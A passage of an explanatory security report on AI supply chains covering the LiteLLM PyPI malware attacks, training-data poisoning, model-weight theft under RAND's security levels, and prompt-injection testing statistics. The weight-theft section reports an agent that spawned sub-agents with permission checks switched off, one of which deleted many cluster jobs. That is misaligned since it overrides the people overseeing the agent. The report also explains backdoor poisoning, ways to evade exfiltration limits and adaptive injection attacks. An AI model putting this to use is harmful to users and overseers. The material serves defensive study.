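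A bug in the malware led to its discovery. Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI research company FutureSearch, had a code editor plug-in that depended on LiteLLM. The plug-in fetched version 1.82.8 six minutes after the upload, according to the timeline from FutureSearch (2026). Because of the bug, the malware kept launching copies of itself until the machine froze, and McMahon investigated with the help of Claude Code, an AI coding agent. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) also notes that LiteLLM's page on the code-hosting site GitHub had no release with that number, which anyone could have checked. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the bug.

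Sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, with PyPI blocking the downloads at 11:25. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, which is almost certainly right, since PyPI did the blocking. The 11:25 time is also hard to reconcile with Integrity360's (2026) timeline, in which FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, after the supposed block. Counting from the first upload, PyPI's intervals put the first report at about 11:58 and the block at about 13:11. Integrity360 puts the block at 13:38, far closer to PyPI's time than to the shorter estimates.

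The shorter estimate also explains why the download counts differ. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in 46 minutes, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. Neither number shows how many victims there were, because one company's automated systems can download a package hundreds of times a day.

### Mercor and the other victims

Mercor recruits human experts for AI developers, so it is part of their supply chain. It confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ had already claimed to have Mercor's data. The samples the group posted referred to internal Slack messages and included two videos that supposedly showed contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. According to TechInformed, Mercor collects CVs, interview recordings and account credentials, but had not confirmed any data theft. A Mercor spokesperson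 declined to say whether the Lapsus$ claims were connected to LiteLLM.

Mercor's case shows that checking only what goes into its own product isn't enough to protect an AI developer. The developer could keep LiteLLM out of all its software and still have confidential projects exposed through a contractor that used it.

In August 2026, Ofonagoro reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that malicious LiteLLM releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, although the title states the exposure as fact. The malware's ability to read a password doesn't prove that anyone used it, but the organisation has to replace the password either way.

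LiteLLM was one of many targets. In May attackers published a malicious version 2.4.6 of the French developer Mistral's Python package, though Mistral had never released a version 2.4.6. The same campaign hit more than 170 packages on npm, the equivalent of PyPI for JavaScript, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Investigators linked both this campaign and the one that hit LiteLLM to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two alleged members.

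### The second LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after the March attack. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes separate environments for tests and security scans, a separate repository for releases, and signatures on its container images (ready-to-run copies of the software). LiteLLM also adopted Trusted Publishing, which lets a named pipeline upload to PyPI with credentials that expire quickly. These were sensible responses, but attackers still got malware into version 1.107.0 in October.

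*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file but never cancelled the key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the tool, which held a GitHub credential belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole account. With that credential, the attacker ran automated jobs that stole further secrets, including two engineers' credentials. Zanki independently found evidence of those jobs (*New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, 2026).

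The attacker then changed the release pipeline so that it took its code from a malicious repository. Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen credential to start a release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's credential would have let the attacker remove the stricter rule anyway.

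As a result, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware (LiteLLM, 2026). It was available on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes on 21 October. In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

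### Which checks would have helped

| Customer's check | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file made before the attack | Blocks the malware | Blocks the malware |
| Three-day wait before installing new versions | Blocks it, because PyPI acted within hours | Blocks it, for the same reason |
| Comparison with the hash supplied alongside the release | No help | No help |
| Matching release on GitHub | Exposes the malware | Unreliable, because the attacker controlled the GitHub account |
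| Signature or build provenance | Would expose it if LiteLLM had already been signing its packages | Probably passes, because the official pipeline did the work |
| Reading the public source code | No help | No help, because the pipeline took its code from elsewhere |
| Bill of materials | Speeds up the search for affected systems | Speeds up the search for affected systems |

Pinning package versions took the least effort of these checks and did the most good. In March, customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because LiteLLM had pinned the packages inside it. But a lock file, which records exact package versions, protects only the product it belongs to. If Pellmore published a package that accepted any recent version of LiteLLM, Pellmore's lock file would not protect people who installed that package.

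Pinned versions also go out of date, and a customer who never updates misses the fixes for real flaws. PyPI therefore recommends waiting before installing a new release, with three days as its example, and running a separate scan so that urgent security fixes can skip the wait. The wait only helps if somebody finds the malware before it ends. The March malware was found because the attackers made a mistake they are unlikely to repeat, and a less noticeable version might have gone undetected for more than three days.

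FutureSearch argued that Trusted Publishing would have prevented the March attack. It probably would have blocked the route the attackers took, since the scanner would have had no long-lived PyPI credential to steal. FutureSearch added that an attacker would then have had to take over the pipeline itself, which is what happened in October. Provenance might still have helped if it had named the malicious repository and customers had compared that name with the one they expected. Keyless signing, which LiteLLM adopted in November, wouldn't have helped, because the hijacked pipeline could also have signed the release that way.

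LiteLLM was better placed than its customers to stop both attacks. Pinning Trivy to a known hash would probably have prevented the first, and cancelling one exposed key would have prevented the second. Customers can't tell from the package whether LiteLLM took these steps, so they would have to ask for the pipeline's settings and a record of when staff cancelled each exposed key.

### How often the evidence exists

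FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on LiteLLM in March had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. Most set only a minimum version or no limit. About 9% pinned an exact safe version, and another 3% set a maximum that happened to exclude the malicious ones. PyPI estimated from download rates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations took the latest version.

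Model signing is newer than package signing, and customers can't count on finding a signature. The chipmaker Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue in March 2025. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, shows a hash for each large file. Customers can use the hash to detect a damaged download, but it comes from the same site as the file, so it gives little protection if an attacker takes over the publisher's account.

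Documentation of training data is poor even among the best-known developers. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was one of the areas where companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may come from the new questions and companies added to the index. A complete AI bill of materials would need much of the information that these companies withhold.

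### Why training data is harder to trace than code

Someone who distrusts a program can sometimes rebuild it from the source code and compare hashes. This rarely works for a large model. Repeating the training can cost millions of dollars, and small differences in how the chips do arithmetic usually produce different weights even from identical data. An outsider therefore can't confirm a developer's list of datasets by rebuilding the model from it.

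Web data can also change after someone has listed it. Many public image datasets contain only web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that some of these addresses were on expired domains that anyone could buy. They calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in either of two large datasets for $60. Developers could detect replaced pictures by checking each download against a published hash, but they would also reject pictures that a website had resized for harmless reasons.

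Data gets harder to trace to its origin as developers process it. They remove duplicates, translate text, mix collections and use other models to write new examples. A contractor's records may show which worker submitted an answer without showing whether the worker wrote it or pasted it from a chatbot. A developer that starts from somebody else's base model inherits the effects of data it has never seen.

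A small amount of bad data can change how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). They added documents to the training data that taught each model to produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

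Gibberish is a fairly harmless result. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a much larger model do something more complicated, or that the effect would survive all the later training that commercial models receive. But it does weaken the common reassurance that checking nearly all the training data is enough. A developer that has checked the origin of 99.9% of a billion documents still has a million unchecked ones, several thousand times as many as the attack needed.

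Pellmore can still ask Torvane for the sources and collection dates that ETSI recommends keeping, hashes of the data as it stood at training time, and the number of documents the filters removed. These records can't rule out poisoning that nobody has discovered, so Pellmore should also limit the damage a poisoned model could do. If the model only flags suspicious emails, and the rules about recipients stay in ordinary code, a hidden trigger could make the model miss an attack but not send a message.

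## Protecting model weights from theft

A developer that checks every dataset and package it brings in can still have its finished model stolen. Pellmore rents its main model and never holds the weights, so it can't protect them itself and depends on how well the developer does. A thief could test millions of malicious emails on a private copy without being noticed, then send Pellmore's customers only the ones that work.

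### Why weights are worth stealing

Most work on the subject builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the research organisation RAND (2024). Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model of that period cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards, since a private copy has no filter, no log and no account for the developer to close.

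A company can cancel stolen access to a model, but it cannot get back weights that have been copied. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers obtained an access key that opened several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a 186-page document, Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. RAND counts one or arguably two cases in which a leading model leaked irreversibly, citing leaks from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

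Criminals might sell stolen weights or demand a ransom, and a competitor could use them to save years of research. An intelligence service might want a model's hacking skills without its refusals. Insiders may act for money, out of a grudge or under threat. RAND lists 38 ways to gain access to weights, most of which attackers have already used. Many of them, such as bribery, extortion, getting an accomplice hired and armed break-ins, involve no hacking. Good defences against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defences against another, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

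Securing weights also doesn't prevent distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. US agencies warned in September 2026 that six AI companies based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic expects defences against distillation to make weight theft more attractive by removing a cheaper alternative.

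### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. Every level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Basic encryption; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never laptops; outside security reviews |
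| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and insiders | Several people's approval for sensitive access; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable states, which can each run more than 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which those states give top priority | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

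The levels are informed guesses. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also warned that its lists of controls were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that announces it has reached SL3 is therefore judging its own security, unless it names an outside assessor who had access to its systems.

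In 2024 RAND judged that Security Level 5 (SL5) wasn't yet possible, and much of the work since has tried to make it so. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and national security are working on a roadmap and standard. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls adapted from NIST's general catalogue and a target date of 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a company has to plan those years ahead. A proposal from IFP, a US think tank, calls for a national effort to reach the same level.

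RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to research know-how, with a parallel set of five levels. Someone can pass on a valuable training trick in a short conversation, so controls that rely on the large size of weight files don't protect this know-how.

### The main controls

The simplest control is to let fewer people read the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. An access list can also understate exposure if it omits automated accounts or technicians at the cloud companies whose machines hold the weights. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows Claude running on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it matters a good deal whose employees are counted.

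With two-person approval, a lone thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. However, the software checks only that two accounts have approved, and one intruder may control both, as in the October attack on LiteLLM. Hardware security keys, small devices that staff need to log in, make this harder because a thief can't copy them remotely.

Most people who work with a model never need the weights file itself. With a hardened interface, a researcher sends a question or a training job to a program that runs the model and returns only the result. RAND recommends that this program offer few functions and contain little outside code, since every extra function is another possible way to extract the file. A good interface also partly eases the dispute over how many people should have access, because hundreds of people can use the model while only a dozen can read the weights.

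Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but the chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine may be able to read them then. The main defense is confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data even from whoever runs the machine. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, although it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

An insider-threat programme typically combines vetting, monitoring for unusual behaviour and a way to report concerns about a colleague. Such programmes now have to cover AI agents too. According to ai.rud.is's account of Anthropic's August report, an employee whose AI use wasn't in the logs gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic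 found out because the jobs were missing, so an agent that quietly copied files might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems.

A serious attempt to defeat any of these controls gives the best evidence of whether it works. At SL4, RAND expects developers to keep trying to steal their own weights, by hand and with automated tools.

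### How long a theft takes under a traffic limit

Weights are much larger than most secrets, so a developer can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. The time needed to copy a model is its size (the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one) divided by the permitted rate. A model with 500 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 1 terabyte.

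| Situation | Data to move | Total rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast connection | 1 terabyte | 100 megabytes a second | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Strict limit | 1 terabyte | 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days |
| Strict limit, weights compressed to half a byte each | 250 gigabytes | 10 gigabytes a day | 25 days |
| Strict limit set separately on each of 20 machines | 1 terabyte | 200 gigabytes a day | 5 days |
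| Cautious thief who uses a tenth of the strict limit | 1 terabyte | 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days |

The 100-day figure assumes that the thief copies every parameter at full precision, uses the whole allowance every day, and can send data out by only one route. The third and fourth rows show how much the figure depends on these assumptions. Compression usually makes a model slightly worse, but a thief may accept that. The limit also has to apply to the combined output of all machines, or an intruder who controls 20 of them can send a twentieth of the file from each.

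A strict limit on outgoing data is difficult to combine with ordinary business. Ten gigabytes is roughly 10 million answers of 170 words each, and a popular chatbot sends far more than that in a day. The developer therefore needs a separate, text-only route for answers, and must monitor it because an intruder could hide pieces of the weights in replies that look normal. Engineers also sometimes need to move whole models between data centres. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for a physical bandwidth limit around the weights, with encrypted disks for transfers that exceed it.

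A limit only slows a theft, so someone still has to detect it before it finishes. If monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting the theft on any given day, a theft that takes three hours will probably succeed, while one that takes 100 days has a 99.4% chance of being detected. This calculation optimistically assumes that each day brings an independent chance of detection. A thief using a route that nobody monitors is no more likely to be caught on the hundredth day than on the first.

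At a minimum, the developer has to monitor:

- the running total sent to each destination over months, since a daily alarm would miss the cautious thief in the last row
- every exit from the protected machines, including backups and the route for answers
- any change to the limit itself, or any exemption from it
- copies of the weights outside the protected area, and disks that people carry out of the building

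The fourth item is easy to neglect. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 task force said that some AI developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Limits at the data centre can't stop a thief from taking those copies, and a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

Some of RAND's experts considered limits on outbound traffic incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced limits it called preliminary and said it hoped eventually to lower them enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being caught. The announcement didn't give a rate, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how long a theft would take.

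### What Anthropic says about its weights

Anthropic has published more about weight security than most developers, some of it unflattering. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic said these included more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

ASL-3 sounds like RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders, but it covers less. Eight days before the release, a new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats ASL-3 must protect against. The new one excluded any insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, even though these insiders are the best placed to steal them.

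When it launched Opus 4, Anthropic listed sophisticated insiders among the threats it would keep working on. In February 2026 it wrote more bluntly that defending against such insiders and against states would take more investment than it had "currently achieved". That explanation is believable, but nobody outside the company can tell whether Opus 4 would have met the old wording on launch day.

The policy changed again on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some commitments only make sense if competitors match them, because otherwise it would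 fall behind. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that SL4 is now among the industry recommendations. Anthropic's argument has some force, since a more careless developer might take the lead, but customers have lost a promise they could have seen Anthropic break.

The February risk report lists ten weight-security controls, including two-person approval, hardware keys, traffic limits and a rule that only approved software can run on employees' devices. The only redaction it marks in that list is on two-person approval. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which. Readers therefore know that most of the controls have limitations, but not how serious they are.

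In the August report, Anthropic also said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet withstand sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. Anthropic can assess its own security, and its admission of weakness needs less checking than a claim of strength would. It has no way to inspect its rivals' security, although nothing public contradicts what it said about them.

Outside assessments support the same conclusion. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to question the exact level, but it hardly affects the main conclusion about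 states, which Anthropic had already conceded. The gap in Anthropic's protection against insiders also makes "just below SL3" plausible under RAND's definition.

Anthropic's plans are easier to follow because they have dates. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and moved the deadline for a research project on them from 15 May to 30 September. On 19 October, it reported that it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It also reported that it had put little work into the matching physical security. Its next big target is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027.

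### What other developers say

Other developers' 2025 frameworks are less specific about protecting weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security for models with "High" capability and gives examples such as restricted access and regular third-party audits, but it doesn't use RAND's levels. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses them to recommend roughly SL2 for a model that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, and SL4 for one that could automate AI research.

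In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta limits access to the riskiest models to a small number of experts and promises to protect against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI claimed in its August 2025 framework that its security could stop a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state. Companies revise these documents often, so a customer should check which version was in force when the developer released a given model.

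DeepSeek and several other leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models. RAND notes that once anyone can download a model, guarding the developer's own copy no longer keeps the weights secret. Theft remains a concern for models whose weights these companies haven't published.

| Claim | Could an outsider test it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has more than 100 security controls | Only with inside access, and the count says little about how strong they are |
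| A second Anthropic employee approves access to weights | An auditor could read the approval log and try to get in alone |
| Anthropic will finish most of its list by July 2027 | Anyone can see whether it announces this on time; only someone with access can check the work |
| OpenAI's stronger security can include third-party audits | Yes, if OpenAI publishes each audit's date, scope and result |
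| Google DeepMind recommends SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | Anyone can read the recommendation; only an assessor with access can judge the level reached |
| Meta limits its riskiest models to a few experts | An auditor could compare the access list with activity logs |
| xAI can stop motivated attackers who don't work for a state | A successful break-in by hired testers would refute it, but a failed one wouldn't prove it |
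| A Chinese developer has published a model's weights | Yes, by downloading them |

### What developers could safely publish

Anthropic says it redacts its security plans partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. RAND accepts the need for some secrecy but argues that outsiders have to understand how a company's measures translate into actual security, because a theft could harm many people besides the company's owners. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored companies on the public evidence for their weight security. The average score was only 17%, and secrecy is one likely reason.

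Developers have a strong reason to keep some details secret, such as which exit has no alarm, which accounts don't need a hardware key, or what the six redacted caveats are. They have a much weaker reason to withhold summary measures. Suppose a developer announces that between 20 and 50 people can read its weights. A spy learns roughly how many targets there are but not who they are, and could already find likely candidates from job titles online. A customer learns that the number is near the low tens that RAND's stricter experts wanted and not in the thousands.

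The date and result of the last external intrusion test are nearly as safe to publish. The developer would name the testers, say how long they had and what was off limits, and state whether they reached the weights. If they did, the developer could delay publication until it had fixed the flaw. It would also be useful to publish how many days it would take to copy the largest model at the current traffic limit, since knowing this wouldn't help a thief copy it faster.

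Bad figures would be riskier to publish. A developer that admits that 3,000 people can read its weights, or that nobody has tested its defences for two years, tells attackers it is an easy target. But determined attackers will probably find this out anyway, and the customers of a lax company most need to know. Developers could publish the figures after a delay of some months, to give themselves time to improve.

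Companies could also make their numbers look better than they are by leaving out automated accounts and cloud technicians, or by hiring testers who aren't very good. The figures therefore need fixed definitions and an outsider to confirm them. Anthropic has part of this process in place. According to its list of policy updates, since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request external reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

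Anthropic already shares its unredacted safety roadmap with all full-time employees, and it says its defences cannot protect against some insiders. Showing the same document to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement would therefore add very little risk.

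## What security tests before release can show

Suppose Pellmore's email assistant meets its release criterion by following none of the hidden instructions in 2,000 test emails. How much this shows about its security depends on how varied the emails were, who wrote them, and whether the writers could learn from each failed attack.

### How companies attack their own products

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Pellmore hires the testers and agrees in writing which systems they may attack and for how long. They usually begin with software that scans for known flaws, then try by hand to combine small weaknesses into a serious one. At Pellmore, a tester might discover that changing a number in a request lets the access key for one mailbox open another.

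A red team tries to achieve a specific attacker's goal. For example, it might have a month to get one private message out of a customer's mailbox by any route the rules allow, including a phone call to the help desk. The exercise also tests whether staff notice the attack. AI developers use the term more loosely, for people who try to make a model misbehave, often only through the text they give it. Google's specialised teams simulate attacks on its Workspace office software and look for both safety and security flaws.

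An automated attack suite is software that sends a product thousands of attacks and counts how many work. The simplest suites replay a stored collection of attacks. In more advanced ones, a second AI model writes the attacks and revises them based on the results. Google DeepMind (2025) built a system to attack its Gemini models constantly because searching for attacks by hand was too slow for models that change so quickly.

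| | Penetration test | Red team | Automated suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual target | Servers, accounts and code | Whatever leads to the goal, including staff | The model and the software around it |
| Method | Scanning, then manual work within an agreed scope | Imitation of a particular attacker | Thousands of stored or generated attacks |
| Result | A list of flaws and how to reproduce them | An account of how far the team got | A success rate |
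| Likely to miss | How the model reacts to hostile text | Routes the team didn't try | Attacks unlike those in the suite |

Only the automated suite is practical to repeat on every new version, so most of the percentages that companies publish come from such suites. But a product could score perfectly on one and still let an intruder in through a forgotten test server. A vendor that says it "tested" its product should say which kind of test it ran, and against which part of its threat model.

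### Why prompt injection is hard to rule out

If a tester finds the flaw in the mailbox keys, a programmer can add a rule that checks who owns the mailbox, and a reviewer can confirm that every request goes through it. Prompt injection can't be repaired this way, because a model receives instructions and data in one stream. The developer can train the model to ignore suspicious instructions and add filters, but these only make a successful attack less likely. An attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways. Models' answers also vary by chance, so an attack that failed during testing may work when repeated.

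An attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the test report published with the model, points out that someone can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every assistant that follows its instructions. In late 2025, Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*. OpenAI said that December that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

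A good result for one kind of input may not hold for another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the weakness is in text that users paste in themselves. Pellmore's users may well paste a customer's complaint into the assistant, so Pellmore can learn little about that risk from a score for web pages.

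### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability p, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each email an attacker sends has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 emails succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

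A similar calculation applies when every attack fails. Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. The true success rate, p, could still be above zero, but if it were 1%, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make that result even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on p. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this bound. For Pellmore's 2,000 emails it is 0.15%, so the absence of successful attacks is compatible with up to 15 successes in every 10,000 malicious emails.

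Real attempts are rarely independent. The next table compares the formula with measurements from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's coverage of Opus 4.6, and the Fable 5.1 card.

| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
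| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with injection filters | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% |

The formula predicts too many successes in every row because it applies an average success rate to a mixture of easy and hard cases. If attacks always worked on half of a product's weak points and never on the other half, an attacker's chance of success would be 50% after one attempt and still 50% after a hundred. In one of Anthropic's tests, five of 2,800 attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, and all five were in the same one of the 14 scenarios.

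When attempts resemble each other, a clean result also looks more reassuring than it is. If Pellmore produced its 2,000 emails by rewording 20 originals, it tested closer to 20 ideas than 2,000, and the upper bound rises from 0.15% to about 14%.

If an attacker adapts, p is no longer a fixed number. Someone who learns from each failure may do far better on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so the formula can also predict too few successes. The upper bound is even less reliable, because it only covers attacks like those in the test. Three hundred failed attempts by an amateur show almost nothing about what a professional could do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures in tests of the model's own behaviour does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

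### When the attacker adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. In the original tests of most of these defences, attacks had almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original results were accurate for the attacks tested, but a real attacker has no reason to keep using attacks that fail.

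Anthropic cites that paper as a reason not to rely on fixed tests, and its own results show how much a better attacker can change the score. The security company Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios. An older version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 running without filters aimed at prompt injection. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93%.

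The models' ranking also changed with the attacker. The older attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and considerably less often against Opus 5. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and more often against Opus 5. A buyer who chose between the two models using the older figures would have picked Opus 5, which held up worse against the stronger attacker.

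Anthropic considers the stronger test highly permissive toward the attacker. Shade practised on the same scenarios that Gray Swan scored it on and had 200 attempts at each, whereas real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its system and risk detection each time they try. This objection is reasonable for a system inside a bank but weaker for Pellmore, because anyone can buy a subscription and practise on their own mailbox before emailing a victim.

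Developers have responded partly by building attackers that learn. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections that work, and Google DeepMind describes its own tests in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). These tests are much better than replaying old attacks, but a company's own attacker may miss the same weaknesses its engineers overlook.

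They have also added layers of defence. In the strongest setting of its agent products, Anthropic uses one filter on material entering the model and another on the actions the model tries to take, so an attack has to get past both. Google expects no single defence to solve the problem, according to *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. Microsoft has developed FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as blocking these attacks deterministically by controlling how information flows through the system. Fixed rules of this kind, like Pellmore's rule about recipients, are easier to verify than a model's judgement, but they protect only against the actions they cover.

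### Published results for recent models

The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 contains some of the most detailed figures any developer has published. In this table, "filters" means filters specifically for prompt injection.

| Task | Attacker | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 37 scenarios | Gray Swan's stored attacks, 15 attempts | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not part of the test |
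| Coding, 40 scenarios | Older Shade, 200 attempts each | 9.26% of attempts; 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts; 18 scenarios |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Stronger Shade, 200 attempts each | 56.87% of attempts; 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer by sight, 14 scenarios | Shade, 200 attempts each | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Professional testers' attacks, 10 attempts each | 2.64% of attempts; 10 scenarios | No successes |

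Gray Swan ran the mixed benchmark and the coding tests, and Anthropic designed the browsing test itself. No browsing attack succeeded, but that result also relied on the second filter, which checks outgoing actions. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.3%, but counting each scenario once gives 2.7%. The testers had developed the browsing attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1 or to the filters. The browsing result is encouraging, but the test was much easier than the one that produced the 12.80% for coding.

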